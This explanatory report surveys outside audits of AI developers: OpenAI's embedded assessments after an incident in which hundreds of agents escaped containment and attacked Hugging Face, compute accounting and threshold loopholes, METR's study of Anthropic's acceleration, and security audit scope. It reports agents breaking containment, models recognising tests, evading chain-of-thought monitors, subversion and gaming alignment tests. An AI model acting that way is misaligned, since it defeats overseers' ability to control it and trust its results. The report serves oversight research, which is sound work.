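Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated the attack. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later invited them back twice, for six days in total. According to METR's report of 26 August, about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack, and the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. To read them all on site, each of the three investigators would have had to read nearly 4,000 a day.

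They gave much of the analysis to AI agents instead, and acknowledged that such agents have much worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output often missed key details or was wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. Anyone with the logs can check the message counts, but claims about what the attacking agents were trying to do depend on the AI analysts' judgement.

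Greenblatt also said that researchers lack good ways to understand what many agents working together are doing and trying to achieve. That affects what to audit, because a test of one agent on one software task, such as METR's in June, may not show what hundreds of agents do when they can message each other.

Outsiders also can't tell from one incident how often similar ones happen. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports his allegation that the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The allegation may fail in court, but an investigator would need OpenAI's records of all its incidents to confirm or refute it, and six days spent investigating one incident would not be enough. METR's president also placed the attack within industry-wide patterns in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S.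 Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026).

### Tests and real use

An assessor can test a model or study records of what it did while people used it. OpenAI says in *How we measure alignment* that it does both. OpenAI can repeat a fixed test on each new model and compare the results, but a model may recognise the test and change its behaviour. Records of training and real use cover a wider range of tasks, though they can still mislead if the monitoring misses something.

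In a recent study of models that often reason about what a test is for, OpenAI found that the models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one might expect a model to behave better when it recognises a test. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use. If this holds generally, auditors can use tests to rank models but should be wary of using them to estimate how often a model will misbehave. An outsider would need OpenAI's usage records to check the study.

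The difficulty seems to be growing. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reviews the system card (the safety document published with a new model) for two of OpenAI's latest models. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. In the card's section on internal deployment, OpenAI describes controls similar to those for outside customers. Like the safety frameworks, the card is a company's account of itself.

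Findings on internal use also go out of date. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) covers OpenAI's monitoring as of 21 July, but not changes then in progress.

### OpenAI's four engagements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, sets out what Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine. It limits the initial work to alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. This addresses the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed, but leaves out what customers do with the models. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, described its terms separately in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

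| Assessor | Question | Models or runs | Duration | Stated omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developer, and would OpenAI notice? | Selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints; records of internal use | Four months, with a team of six | Anything outside the agreed claims, models and periods |
| METR | How did a model misbehave in training, and what did OpenAI's tests and monitors miss? | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | Not stated | Other runs; the broad survey that METR had proposed |
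| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests, and what do they cover? | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only | Six weeks from early December | Published results on internal-only models; most details of how tests affect releases, left for a later assessment |
| Goodfire | What can the inner workings of a model reveal about faults in training? | Internal models and training runs, not named | Not stated | None stated |

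Apollo's question is about subversion, in which a model secretly undermines its developer's efforts to align or control it or its successors. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. If a model can subvert its controls without leaving readable signs in its reasoning, a clean record of internal use may only mean that nobody noticed the attempts. The fourth claim deserves the most scrutiny because GPT-6.2 Astra has become better at evading monitors.

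Apollo can examine training more closely than METR could in June. According to UA.News, it will receive code, datasets and the results of reinforcement learning runs, including available reasoning and rewards, and can query intermediate checkpoints. It could check whether the grader rewarded a deceptive answer, then compare checkpoints from before and after that reward to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

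Transluce will examine OpenAI's tests more than the models themselves, to see how well the tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing the task properly. OpenAI tried a similar arrangement in 2025, when it asked outsiders to review its methods for estimating the worst-case risks of gpt-oss, an open-weight model, because few organisations outside the major labs could have run the experiments. A review of methods is useful for longer than a test result, since OpenAI can use a better test on every later model. But Transluce could find that the tests are excellent without learning much about how OpenAI acts on the results. OpenAI and Transluce plan a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, with information on how test results affect decisions to release a model.

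Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network. It will monitor training runs, debug unwanted behaviour and improve alignment, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but outsiders shouldn't count it as an audit, because Goodfire has not named a claim it will test or a standard OpenAI could fail.

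### METR's proposal and what OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR's own proposal for an alignment assessment, published in October. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment.

| | METR's October proposal | First phase at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The developer's internal incidents, and whether training hides evidence of worse misalignment | Misaligned behaviour in one training run |
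| Breadth | A broad survey | The largest reinforcement learning run to date |
| Evidence | Ideally, code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions has | Relevant checkpoints, records of the model's attempts in training and tests, and monitoring records for that run |

The agreement covers only one training run, but METR could examine that run in detail. METR sets its own priorities and can revise its searches and experiments as it learns more, within the agreed access and resources. Checkpoints from throughout the run may allow it to tell whether a bad behavior disappeared because the model stopped doing it or because the model got better at hiding it. METR could not determine this for GPT-5.6 Sol. The largest run is a sensible place to start if it produces the most capable model.

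A review of only the largest run does not give METR a view across the company. If agents from a smaller run had broken into an outside system last month, METR could do excellent work on the largest run and never come across the incident. Mowshowitz notes that METR had asked to analyse internal incidents and used Hugging Face as its example. A review of many incidents could show whether the same failure keeps recurring, which would be hard to learn from one run.

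OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed on another assessment of monitoring, broader than the summer's, but have not settled its scope.

### Starting small

OpenAI's main reason for these limits is the lack of agreed standards for embedded assessments. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the company told NPR it expects to deepen the relationships over time and share what it learns. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving assessors deep access to the tools and models that matter most for key safety claims. OpenAI also argues that different questions need different arrangements. For example, an assessor may have to work on site for months to study a sensitive system but can test a released model remotely.

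A pilot is reasonable because an assessor who has never worked at an AI developer may not know what to ask for. A four-month project on four claims is also more likely to produce a clear result than a vague mandate to look at everything.

Mowshowitz objects that none of the four engagements checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and keeps its commitments, which he considers an evaluator's primary job. The terms support his objection, since Apollo tests claims about how models behave, METR studies a training run, Transluce reviews tests, and Goodfire examines the internal workings of networks. None of this work would show, for example, whether a committee had approved a model before wide internal use. The planned Transluce follow-up comes closest to such a check, because it would touch on release decisions.

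A lack of standards does not explain this omission very well. Researchers disagree about how to measure alignment, but auditors in many industries already know how to compare a promise with meeting minutes, dates and approvals. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety. An auditor could check OpenAI's report, for example, against its training schedules and records of computing power.

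Other critics think the whole approach is too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow in scope. Tomek Korbak argues that embedded auditing can achieve its aims only if auditors get employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, and OpenAI has since fired him, so he knows the subject well but is hardly neutral. Nathan Calvin of Encode called METR's part extremely narrow, but regards the four collaborations as reasonable and worthwhile if better ones follow.

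### Proposals for internal use

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 proposal from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends that assessors examine at least three parts of internal AI use: how the company monitors its agents, what security controls and permissions apply to them, and how well aligned the models are. OpenAI's engagements concentrate on alignment. Apollo will also ask whether OpenAI could detect subversion, and METR may examine monitoring again. None of the announced questions is about permissions, even though the Hugging Face attack began when agents got out of an environment that should have contained them.

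GovAI also wants continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. If an assessor found that controls were getting worse, outsiders would learn of it within about three months. Transluce's six-week assessment will end before its follow-up begins, and OpenAI could introduce a new internal model in the gap. Continuous assessment would require far more from the few organisations that can do it.

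METR divides the subject differently, with separate proposals for alignment, control and the acceleration of AI research. A control assessment examines whether a developer's internal agents could cause serious harm without being caught, so it covers permissions and monitoring together. METR has carried out an acceleration assessment at Anthropic, but OpenAI has announced no equivalent. That gap is notable now that OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for self-improvement. It is the first model at that level that OpenAI has released to customers.

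Researchers also disagree about how to choose the questions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer. The developer then has to commit to claims that could prove wrong, and readers can see what the assessor tested. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the field is ready for this. She argues that companies rarely make structured claims that anyone can cleanly check, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. A model may score well on alignment tests only because its training taught it to game them.

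Apollo's four claims at OpenAI partly address this objection because they are specific enough to be refuted. One confirmed attempt at subversion during internal use would disprove the third claim. Proving it would be much harder, because assessors would have to know they had missed no attempts. Like other narrow audits, a list of claims can also miss problems that nobody thought to include. In June 2026, few people would have listed the claim that hundreds of isolated test agents would not find a way to exchange messages. Assessors therefore also need time to look for problems that no claim covers.

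## How compute is counted and checked

Records of computing power, or compute, can reveal a model that a developer left off the list it gave an assessor. The EU and California also use the amount of compute used to train a model to determine which developers they regulate most closely.

A compute audit could check any of four quantities.

| Quantity | A question an auditor might ask | What happens now | What people propose |
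|---|---|---|---|
| The total spent on a model | Did training take more than 10^26 operations? | The developer estimates it and reports it where a law requires | Itemised accounts that an auditor can check |
| The split between projects | How much went to making models more capable, and how much to safety? | Anthropic measures and reports its own split | A log of every job, with outside checks |
| The chips a company holds | How many chips does it own or rent, and where? | Cloud companies keep records of the chips they rent out, mainly for billing | Chip registries; reports on large clusters |
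| What the chips were doing | Was this cluster training a model or answering customers? | Cloud companies can often tell, if the customer isn't hiding anything | Meters built into the chips |

An accurate figure for one quantity may reveal little about the others. A developer could correctly report the total compute for its best-known model and leave out a second model. A full count of its chips would show that it had enough to train the second model, but not that it did so.

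### Estimating the total

The usual estimate of training compute is C ≈ 6ND, where C is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that it trains on. For each token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust that parameter takes about four more operations. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 23.3 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (5×10^11) × (2.33×10^13), or 7×10^25 FLOP.

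The formula suits pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Many current models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these N should count only the parameters used. The formula fits reinforcement learning less well. The model spends much of that stage generating attempts, which takes about two operations per parameter per token, and it may learn from only some of them.

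An auditor can also calculate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40% of that, 20,000 chips would need about 101 days to perform 7×10^25 operations.

The two estimates use different records, so each can be used to check the other. If the developer's description of the model implies 7×10^25 operations, but its data centre kept 30,000 such chips equally busy for those 101 days, about 3.5×10^25 operations remain unexplained. The developer may have used them for harmless experiments, but the auditor can now ask what they were for.

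### What the EU and California count

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Its developer then has extra duties, including testing the model and reporting serious incidents. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, point to a recital (an explanatory passage) that includes in this total the compute used for all activities meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment. Its examples are pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, which is training material written by another model.

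In June 2025 the European Commission published draft guidelines on how to count compute. According to *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025), the draft would include data preparation and the "teacher" models whose outputs a new model learns from, and would accept reasonable estimates. The EU has a separate compute test for companies that modify somebody else's model.

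California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, ten times higher. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data or abandoned runs.

Differences in how compute is counted can decide whether a law applies. Suppose an invented developer, Larkfield, trains a model called Rowan. The final pretraining run takes 7×10^25 FLOP, and reinforcement learning takes another 2×10^25. Larkfield also uses 1×10^25 FLOP on synthetic data for Rowan and 1.5×10^25 on abandoned runs.

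| What Larkfield counts | Total (FLOP) | More than 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| The final pretraining run only | 7×10^25 | No |
| That run and reinforcement learning | 9×10^25 | No |
| Those two and synthetic data | 1×10^26 | No, exactly on the line |
| Everything, including abandoned runs | 1.15×10^26 | Yes |

In the EU, the choice doesn't affect the presumption, because the final run alone is seven times the threshold. In California, it could determine whether Rowan is a frontier model. Larkfield's lawyers would presumably count only the items SB 53 names, which total 9×10^25. The state could reply that the law lists what the count must include but doesn't rule out other items. Even with the synthetic data, Rowan would only equal the threshold, and the law requires more than 10^26. Whether Rowan is a frontier model therefore depends on whether the abandoned runs count, and the law doesn't mention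 them.

A small error could also determine whether Larkfield crosses the threshold. Suppose it calculated its 9×10^25 from hardware records, assuming that its chips achieved 40% of their top speed. If they actually achieved 45%, the true figure would be just over 10^26. An auditor who finds a developer slightly below a threshold should therefore check the assumptions as carefully as the list of activities.

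If Larkfield already has a larger model that passed 10^26, it is a frontier developer however Rowan's compute is counted. The dispute would then mostly concern the duties that apply to each new model, such as publishing a report on it. If Rowan were its largest model, Larkfield would have much more to gain from a narrow count.

Thresholds also become outdated quickly. Pistillo and Villalobos report that at the end of 2024, about 20 models appeared to exceed 10^25 and no known model exceeded 10^26. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites research finding that the training compute of frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, the largest models go from 10^25 to 10^26 in about 20 months. Ansari also cites a recommendation to raise the EU threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. The Commission can already amend the threshold, but the Act contains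 no formula for doing so.

### Seven accounting principles

Casper and colleagues propose principles for lawmakers and standards bodies that have to decide what counts:

1. Count all the compute and technical costs that went into the final system, including abandoned work, data preparation and teacher models.
2. Leave out the cost of making resources that were already openly available, such as a public dataset.
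3. Leave out work that only reduces risks to society and doesn't make the model more capable.
4. Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable.
5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check, with reasons for every estimate and exemption.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and for compute, so that passing either one triggers the rules.
7. Update the thresholds and the accounting standards regularly, perhaps every quarter or half-year.

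The first principle mainly addresses distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on a teacher's outputs. The student can learn a great deal with little compute because the teacher already acquired the knowledge in its own training. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a widely quoted budget of $6 million. DeepSeek produced it partly by distilling its more powerful R1 model, and the $6 million excluded the cost of training R1. The Frontier Model Forum's earlier guidelines, published in 2024, would allow the same omission.

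The first principle would raise Rowan's total further if Larkfield had trained the model that wrote the synthetic data. The 1×10^25 listed for that data covers only the compute used to write it. The principle would add the compute used to train the model, which could easily exceed everything else on the list.

The second principle seems reasonable because anyone can use a public resource, and its records are often poor. But a developer could abuse it by releasing a half-finished model and then treating it as a public resource whose compute doesn't count. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators might count anything the developer released recently, for example in the six months before the new project began.

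The exemption for safety work is the easiest to exploit. Larkfield's full total of 1.15×10^26 would no longer exceed the threshold if it could classify 1.5×10^25, or three quarters of its reinforcement learning, as safety work. Some of that training might teach Rowan to refuse criminal requests, and some might teach it to follow instructions more closely, which makes it both safer and more useful. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that safety work often can't be cleanly separated from other training. They would require the developer to justify each exemption in its itemised report, which helps only if someone who knows enough about training reads it.

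Separate thresholds for cost and compute would catch some attempts to evade one of them. With only one threshold, a developer could stay below it by switching between human-written data, which is expensive but takes almost no compute, and synthetic data, which is cheap but takes a lot of compute. Having both measures also helps when one is hard to determine. A developer that buys answers from another company's model may not know how much compute they took, but it can use the invoice to report what they cost.

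### Ways to stay below a threshold

Compute thresholds are based on scaling laws, the finding that models trained with more compute tend to perform better in predictable ways. Pistillo and Villalobos examine four techniques that make a model more capable without a matching increase in the training compute that regulators count. Developers already use such techniques for ordinary reasons, so using them isn't evidence of evading the thresholds.

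Fine-tuning is a loophole if regulators look only at the original training run. A developer could train a model to just below the threshold, then continue training it on general data and call it fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They derive this figure from a scaling law in which the model's error is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power 0.15. Reducing the error by 2%, about the smallest improvement they consider statistically reliable, takes 14.4% more compute, which they round up to 15%.

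If this rule treats reinforcement learning as fine-tuning, Larkfield would have to count it, because the 2×10^25 it used is about 29% of the pretraining compute. A model pretrained with 8.7×10^25 would reach 10^26 with about 15% more compute.

The derivation shows when general performance has measurably improved, but a small amount of training on the right material might teach a model a harmful skill while barely changing its average error. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite research in which one method greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the pretraining compute. The 15% rule is a reasonable way to detect disguised retraining, but an auditor shouldn't assume smaller changes are safe.

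*Model reuse* includes distillation and the related methods of kickstarting and reincarnation. In kickstarting, a student model learns from a trained model's demonstrations and can surpass it. In reincarnation, developers use earlier models to speed up a new model's reinforcement learning. The EU count may miss the compute these methods save if the teacher model was below the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators assume a saving of up to about tenfold.

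That multiplier could produce odd results. A student trained with 2×10^25 FLOP would count as 2×10^26. Yet in one set of experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute to match the performance of ordinary ones, a 2.5-fold saving. With a multiplier of 2.5, the same student would count as only 5×10^25. They also cite much larger savings, but some of those examples compare the sizes of two models, and a smaller student may be less capable than its teacher.

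*Model expansion* means enlarging a trained model and continuing its training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this takes 20% to 76% less compute than training a large model from scratch. If Larkfield used 5×10^25 operations to train a model by expansion, training it from scratch might have taken between about 6×10^25 and 2×10^26. A regulator that adjusted for expansion could place the model above or below California's threshold, depending on which end of the range it used.

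*Inference* is the use of a model after training. A model often gives better answers if it can reason for longer or make many attempts, so a developer can train with less compute and use more for each answer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount of inference compute can typically replace about 99% of the training compute. Larger reductions are possible for mathematics and coding, but they require even more inference compute.

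Few companies could afford to use a lot of inference compute for every chatbot customer. It makes more sense for a few valuable tasks, such as a developer's internal research, which is also the hardest use for outsiders to see. Regulators would have trouble counting inference compute because, when training ends, nobody knows how heavily people will use the model. Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to consider it, but it seems easier to make developers test a model with plenty of inference compute than to predict how much people will use.

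### The case against counting everything

A broad count is harder to evade, but it may be a worse measure of what the model can do. Larkfield's researchers may have learned something from an abandoned run, but the run added nothing directly to Rowan's parameters. If two companies build identical models and one wastes more compute, a total that includes the waste makes that company's model look more dangerous.

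Counting all compute could also discourage safety work. If training a model to refuse dangerous requests counts toward a regulatory threshold, a developer near the threshold has a reason to do less of it. Casper and colleagues therefore want an exemption for this kind of training, while Pistillo and Villalobos give the same concern as one reason to ignore small amounts of fine-tuning.

Tracking every modified model would also be impractical, because a regulator would spend most of its time on models that differ little from their originals. Pistillo and Villalobos report that at the end of 2024 Hugging Face listed more than a million models, including more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama. Fine-tuning often takes less than 1% of the compute used in pretraining. Under a 15% rule, fine-tuning a model trained with about 10^26 operations would count only once it cost around $15 million,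 which few organisations could pay.

Compute shared between models is also hard to count. Larkfield may run an experiment that improves five later models, or generate synthetic data that all five use. It could add the full amount of compute to each model's total, which counts it five times, or divide it among the models, which makes each total look small. Casper and colleagues accept that research at a company never separates neatly by model, and that detailed accounts create work for developers and may expose sensitive information.

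An itemised report deals with many of these objections better than a single total. If Larkfield published the four amounts in the table separately, a regulator concerned about capability could leave out the abandoned runs, while one concerned about evasion could include them. Lawmakers would still have to choose which items trigger legal duties, but nobody would mistake Larkfield's choice of what to count for a fact about Rowan.

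### METR's study at Anthropic

Regulators use compute as a stand-in for capability. In a November 2026 study, METR used Anthropic's internal data to compare the two directly and to examine how fast the company's models were improving and why.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic didn't pay METR but supplied free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during that period and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

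Anthropic provided, as Mowshowitz quotes from the report:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models;
- records of training compute in many areas;
- historical data on the efficiency of pretraining and reinforcement learning;
- headcount, amounts of code written and spending on AI agents;
- internal surveys and analyses;
- about 15 interviews with important staff.

In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. METR's conclusions therefore rest on Anthropic's own records, although METR decided how to analyse them.

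The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), this was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published with Haiku 5.5, a recent model, because METR included newer, unreleased models.

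The interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers uncertainty about each model's score but not the choice of models. Other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. When the calculation included models from every developer, the result was 1.4. METR said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

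METR had other evidence, including interviews, for its overall judgement of about twofold. It gave little weight to informal Slack polls in which staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work in October. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for chips to run it.

### How METR ruled out compute growth

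METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic could still have used far more compute in 2026 than in 2025. But if its compute had been growing just as fast in earlier years, the increase would explain continued progress, not a speed-up.

Suppose a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on an index, 5 from additional compute and 5 from better methods and data. They now gain 20. If compute is still growing at the same rate and has the same effect as before, it still contributes 5 points, so better methods and data must contribute 15, three times as much as before.

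METR's full analysis estimated how much of the acceleration came from each of compute, data and improved algorithms, according to a METR statement reproduced by ETV Bharat. With Anthropic's compute records, METR could check whether growth had sped up. Readers can follow the logic but cannot repeat the calculation, because the redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress and key intermediate measures.

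METR was much less sure what had caused the acceleration. Its guess that AI accounted for about 80% of it was subjective, and METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the figure. The period before October 2025 may have been unusually slow for Anthropic, which would make the later speed-up look larger. The index also favours tasks that are easy to specify and grade, so progress on open-ended work may have been slower.

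Anthropic received a report of about 100 pages and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It also provided a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR concluded that the public must rely on METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal.

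METR's access still made a difference. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below twofold and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. The public figure was technically correct, but a reader could easily have imagined something much lower.

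### How the compute is divided

AI developers use compute to run experiments as well as to train models. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this research compute should be given more of the credit for Anthropic's speed-up. If AI helps researchers produce more ideas, the company has a strong incentive to buy more chips to test them. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out.

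In Tadepalli's model, the speed of software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Doubling both inputs doubles the speed, but doubling labour alone multiplies it by only about 1.46. Tadepalli estimates that after this correction, AI itself accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

The argument is partly persuasive, since an idea is of little use until somebody tests it. But an incentive to buy chips doesn't show how many Anthropic bought or what it used them for. An audit of how the company divided its compute could at least settle those factual questions. It would still be debatable whether AI should get credit for experiments that Anthropic ran only because AI had made them worthwhile.

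METR had apparently planned to check the split between capability and safety work, but Bot Mutiny, a small news site, reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway through the study, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, includes the company's own figures on how it allocates compute. Anthropic plans to let embedded evaluators monitor metrics of this kind, so an outside check may still happen.

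The split matters more now that AI companies are discussing a slowdown. A company could promise to use less compute for capability research, and outsiders would need a way to check whether it had. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company record every job its chips perform. Each entry would give the chip-hours used and details such as the chip type, the user, the model, the data, and whether the job was for research or for serving customers. The company would then adjust for the speed of different chips, separate capability work from everything else, and publish each category's share of compute. In their illustration, capability research takes 66% of compute without a slowdown and 20% with one.

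A company under pressure could label a training run as customer service, or leave some chips out of the log. Dean and Larsen say their basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they argue that further measures could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. The proposal dates from November 2026, so the 6% is a prediction about a system that nobody has yet tried hard to cheat. Someone would also have to decide what counts as capability research, which is at least as hard as deciding what counts as safety work under Casper and colleagues' third principle.

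### Self-reported figures and hardware checks

Ansari found in April 2026 that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on developers to report their own compute. None had an independent technical way to confirm a reported total, find an undisclosed training run or detect a developer that had evaded a threshold through distillation or fine-tuning.

In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will. This is reasonable because companies plan large training runs in advance and know roughly how much compute they will use. But the Commission learns only about the models that developers report as being above the threshold. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required reports from developers training models with more than 10^26 operations. It also required reports on large computing clusters,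 regardless of their use. The government revoked the order in January 2025. SB 53 still has a compute threshold, but developers calculate their own compute use.

Cloud companies already hold some independent evidence. They record which chips each customer rents and for how long, and how much power and network capacity the customer uses. In one set of tests that Ansari cites, software used such signals to identify AI training with 95% accuracy. But those customers were not trying to hide their work, and nobody has systematically tested the method against people who are. Each cloud company's records also cover only its own customers, and a developer with its own data centre may not appear in any of them.

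Electricity meters can reveal a large computing site even if its owner doesn't disclose it, but it is hard to tell from their readings whether the site is training AI or running a climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm.

More reliable checks would need chips that count their own operations and are hard to alter without leaving a trace. Nvidia's H100 chips already have performance counters, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and whoever controls the chip's low-level software can access them. These counters might be good enough for checking a cooperative company. A stronger design would put the AI chip and a second processor in a sealed enclosure, where the second processor monitors everything that enters and leaves. This could slow the AI chip down, but nobody has published a figure for how much.

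Another design spreads thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip, each of which can stop the chip from working once it has used up its allowance. The blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100's area. None of these proposals has a working prototype yet, according to the research Ansari reviews. That research estimates that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such a system and another four years to deploy it widely. The system would not cover chips already in data centres unless their owners replaced or adapted them.

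According to Ansari, hardware that can be broken may still be good enough if tampering is likely to show, as with the seals and cameras that inspectors use at nuclear sites. How strong the hardware must be depends on who might tamper with it. A seal may deter a company that risks a fine, but a government with its own chip laboratory could defeat it.

Even a perfect meter could show only that Larkfield's chips performed 1.15×10^26 operations, not that 1.5×10^25 of them went to abandoned runs or that some of the reinforcement learning taught Rowan to refuse dangerous requests. To learn that, an auditor would still need Larkfield's job logs and people who can explain them. The meter's total would make it harder for Larkfield to leave a large job out of the logs.

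## Which security practices, sites and suppliers are examined

The clusters that train a model also hold its weights, which makes them a target for theft. Developers have undergone many independent security audits, but most of these follow standards from the wider software industry, which mainly serve to show customers whether a supplier will keep their data safe. A developer could pass these audits without anyone examining where it keeps its unreleased models.

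### SOC 2 reports

In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls, which are the routines and technical measures the company uses to reduce risks. One common control is to cancel employees' access on the day they leave. For a Type 1 report, the auditor assesses the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, for instance by picking 25 people who left during the year and checking when the company closed their accounts.

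The company sets most of the boundary itself by describing the "system", meaning the services, software, sites and staff that the report covers. In Google's *System and Organization Controls (SOC) 3 Report* (2019), management accepts responsibility for identifying the system and describing its boundaries. The company also chooses the criteria, which must include security and can include availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity (whether the system handles data completely and accurately). The auditor checks that the description is accurate and tests the controls, but doesn't assess whether the company should have described a bigger system. Google Cloud's *SOC 3* explains that a SOC 3 report is public and has the same scope as the related SOC 2 report.

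A developer's SOC 2 report can include its suppliers' controls or leave them out. Suppose the invented developer Larkfield rents servers from a cloud company to run its model Alder for business customers. If Larkfield's report includes the cloud company's controls, the auditor tests those too. Larkfield can also carve them out, which means the report lists the controls that Larkfield expects the cloud company to have, such as guards at the data centre. A reader who wants evidence of the guards then needs the cloud company's own report. Larkfield's auditor still checks that Larkfield monitors the cloud company, which Larkfield might do by reading that report every year.

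When a supplier is carved out, readers can at least see the gap, but a SOC 2 report needn't mention a supplier that plays no part in serving customers. If Larkfield sends an unreleased model to a contractor to test the model's hacking skills, the contractor handles no customer data, so neither Larkfield nor its auditor has much reason to mention the contractor.

### ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 certificates

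ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certified company has a process for finding its risks, choosing controls and correcting whatever fails. A certification body examines the process and issues a certificate, usually valid for three years, with smaller audits in between. The certificate's scope statement defines what the certification covers, and a separate Statement of Applicability lists which of the standard's 93 controls the company applies.

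A now-expired certificate that EY CertifyPoint (2024) issued to Google covers all 93 controls and lists more than 100 data centres and more than 100 offices. Its scope is "limited to Enterprise Customers" and includes only "selected production infrastructure" at those sites. The certificate doesn't mention Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models. DeepMind has its headquarters in London, which is on the list of sites, but a London address doesn't bring a research team's computers into scope. EY CertifyPoint also cautions that, because it works from samples, the certificate is "not meant to express any form of assurance" about how well Google performs against the standard.

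ISO 42001 covers the management of AI systems, but it "does not mandate specific AI controls", according to Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001*. A certified company has a process for handling AI risks but decides which risks it will accept. Two developers could therefore hold the same certificate even if one guards its weights far more closely.

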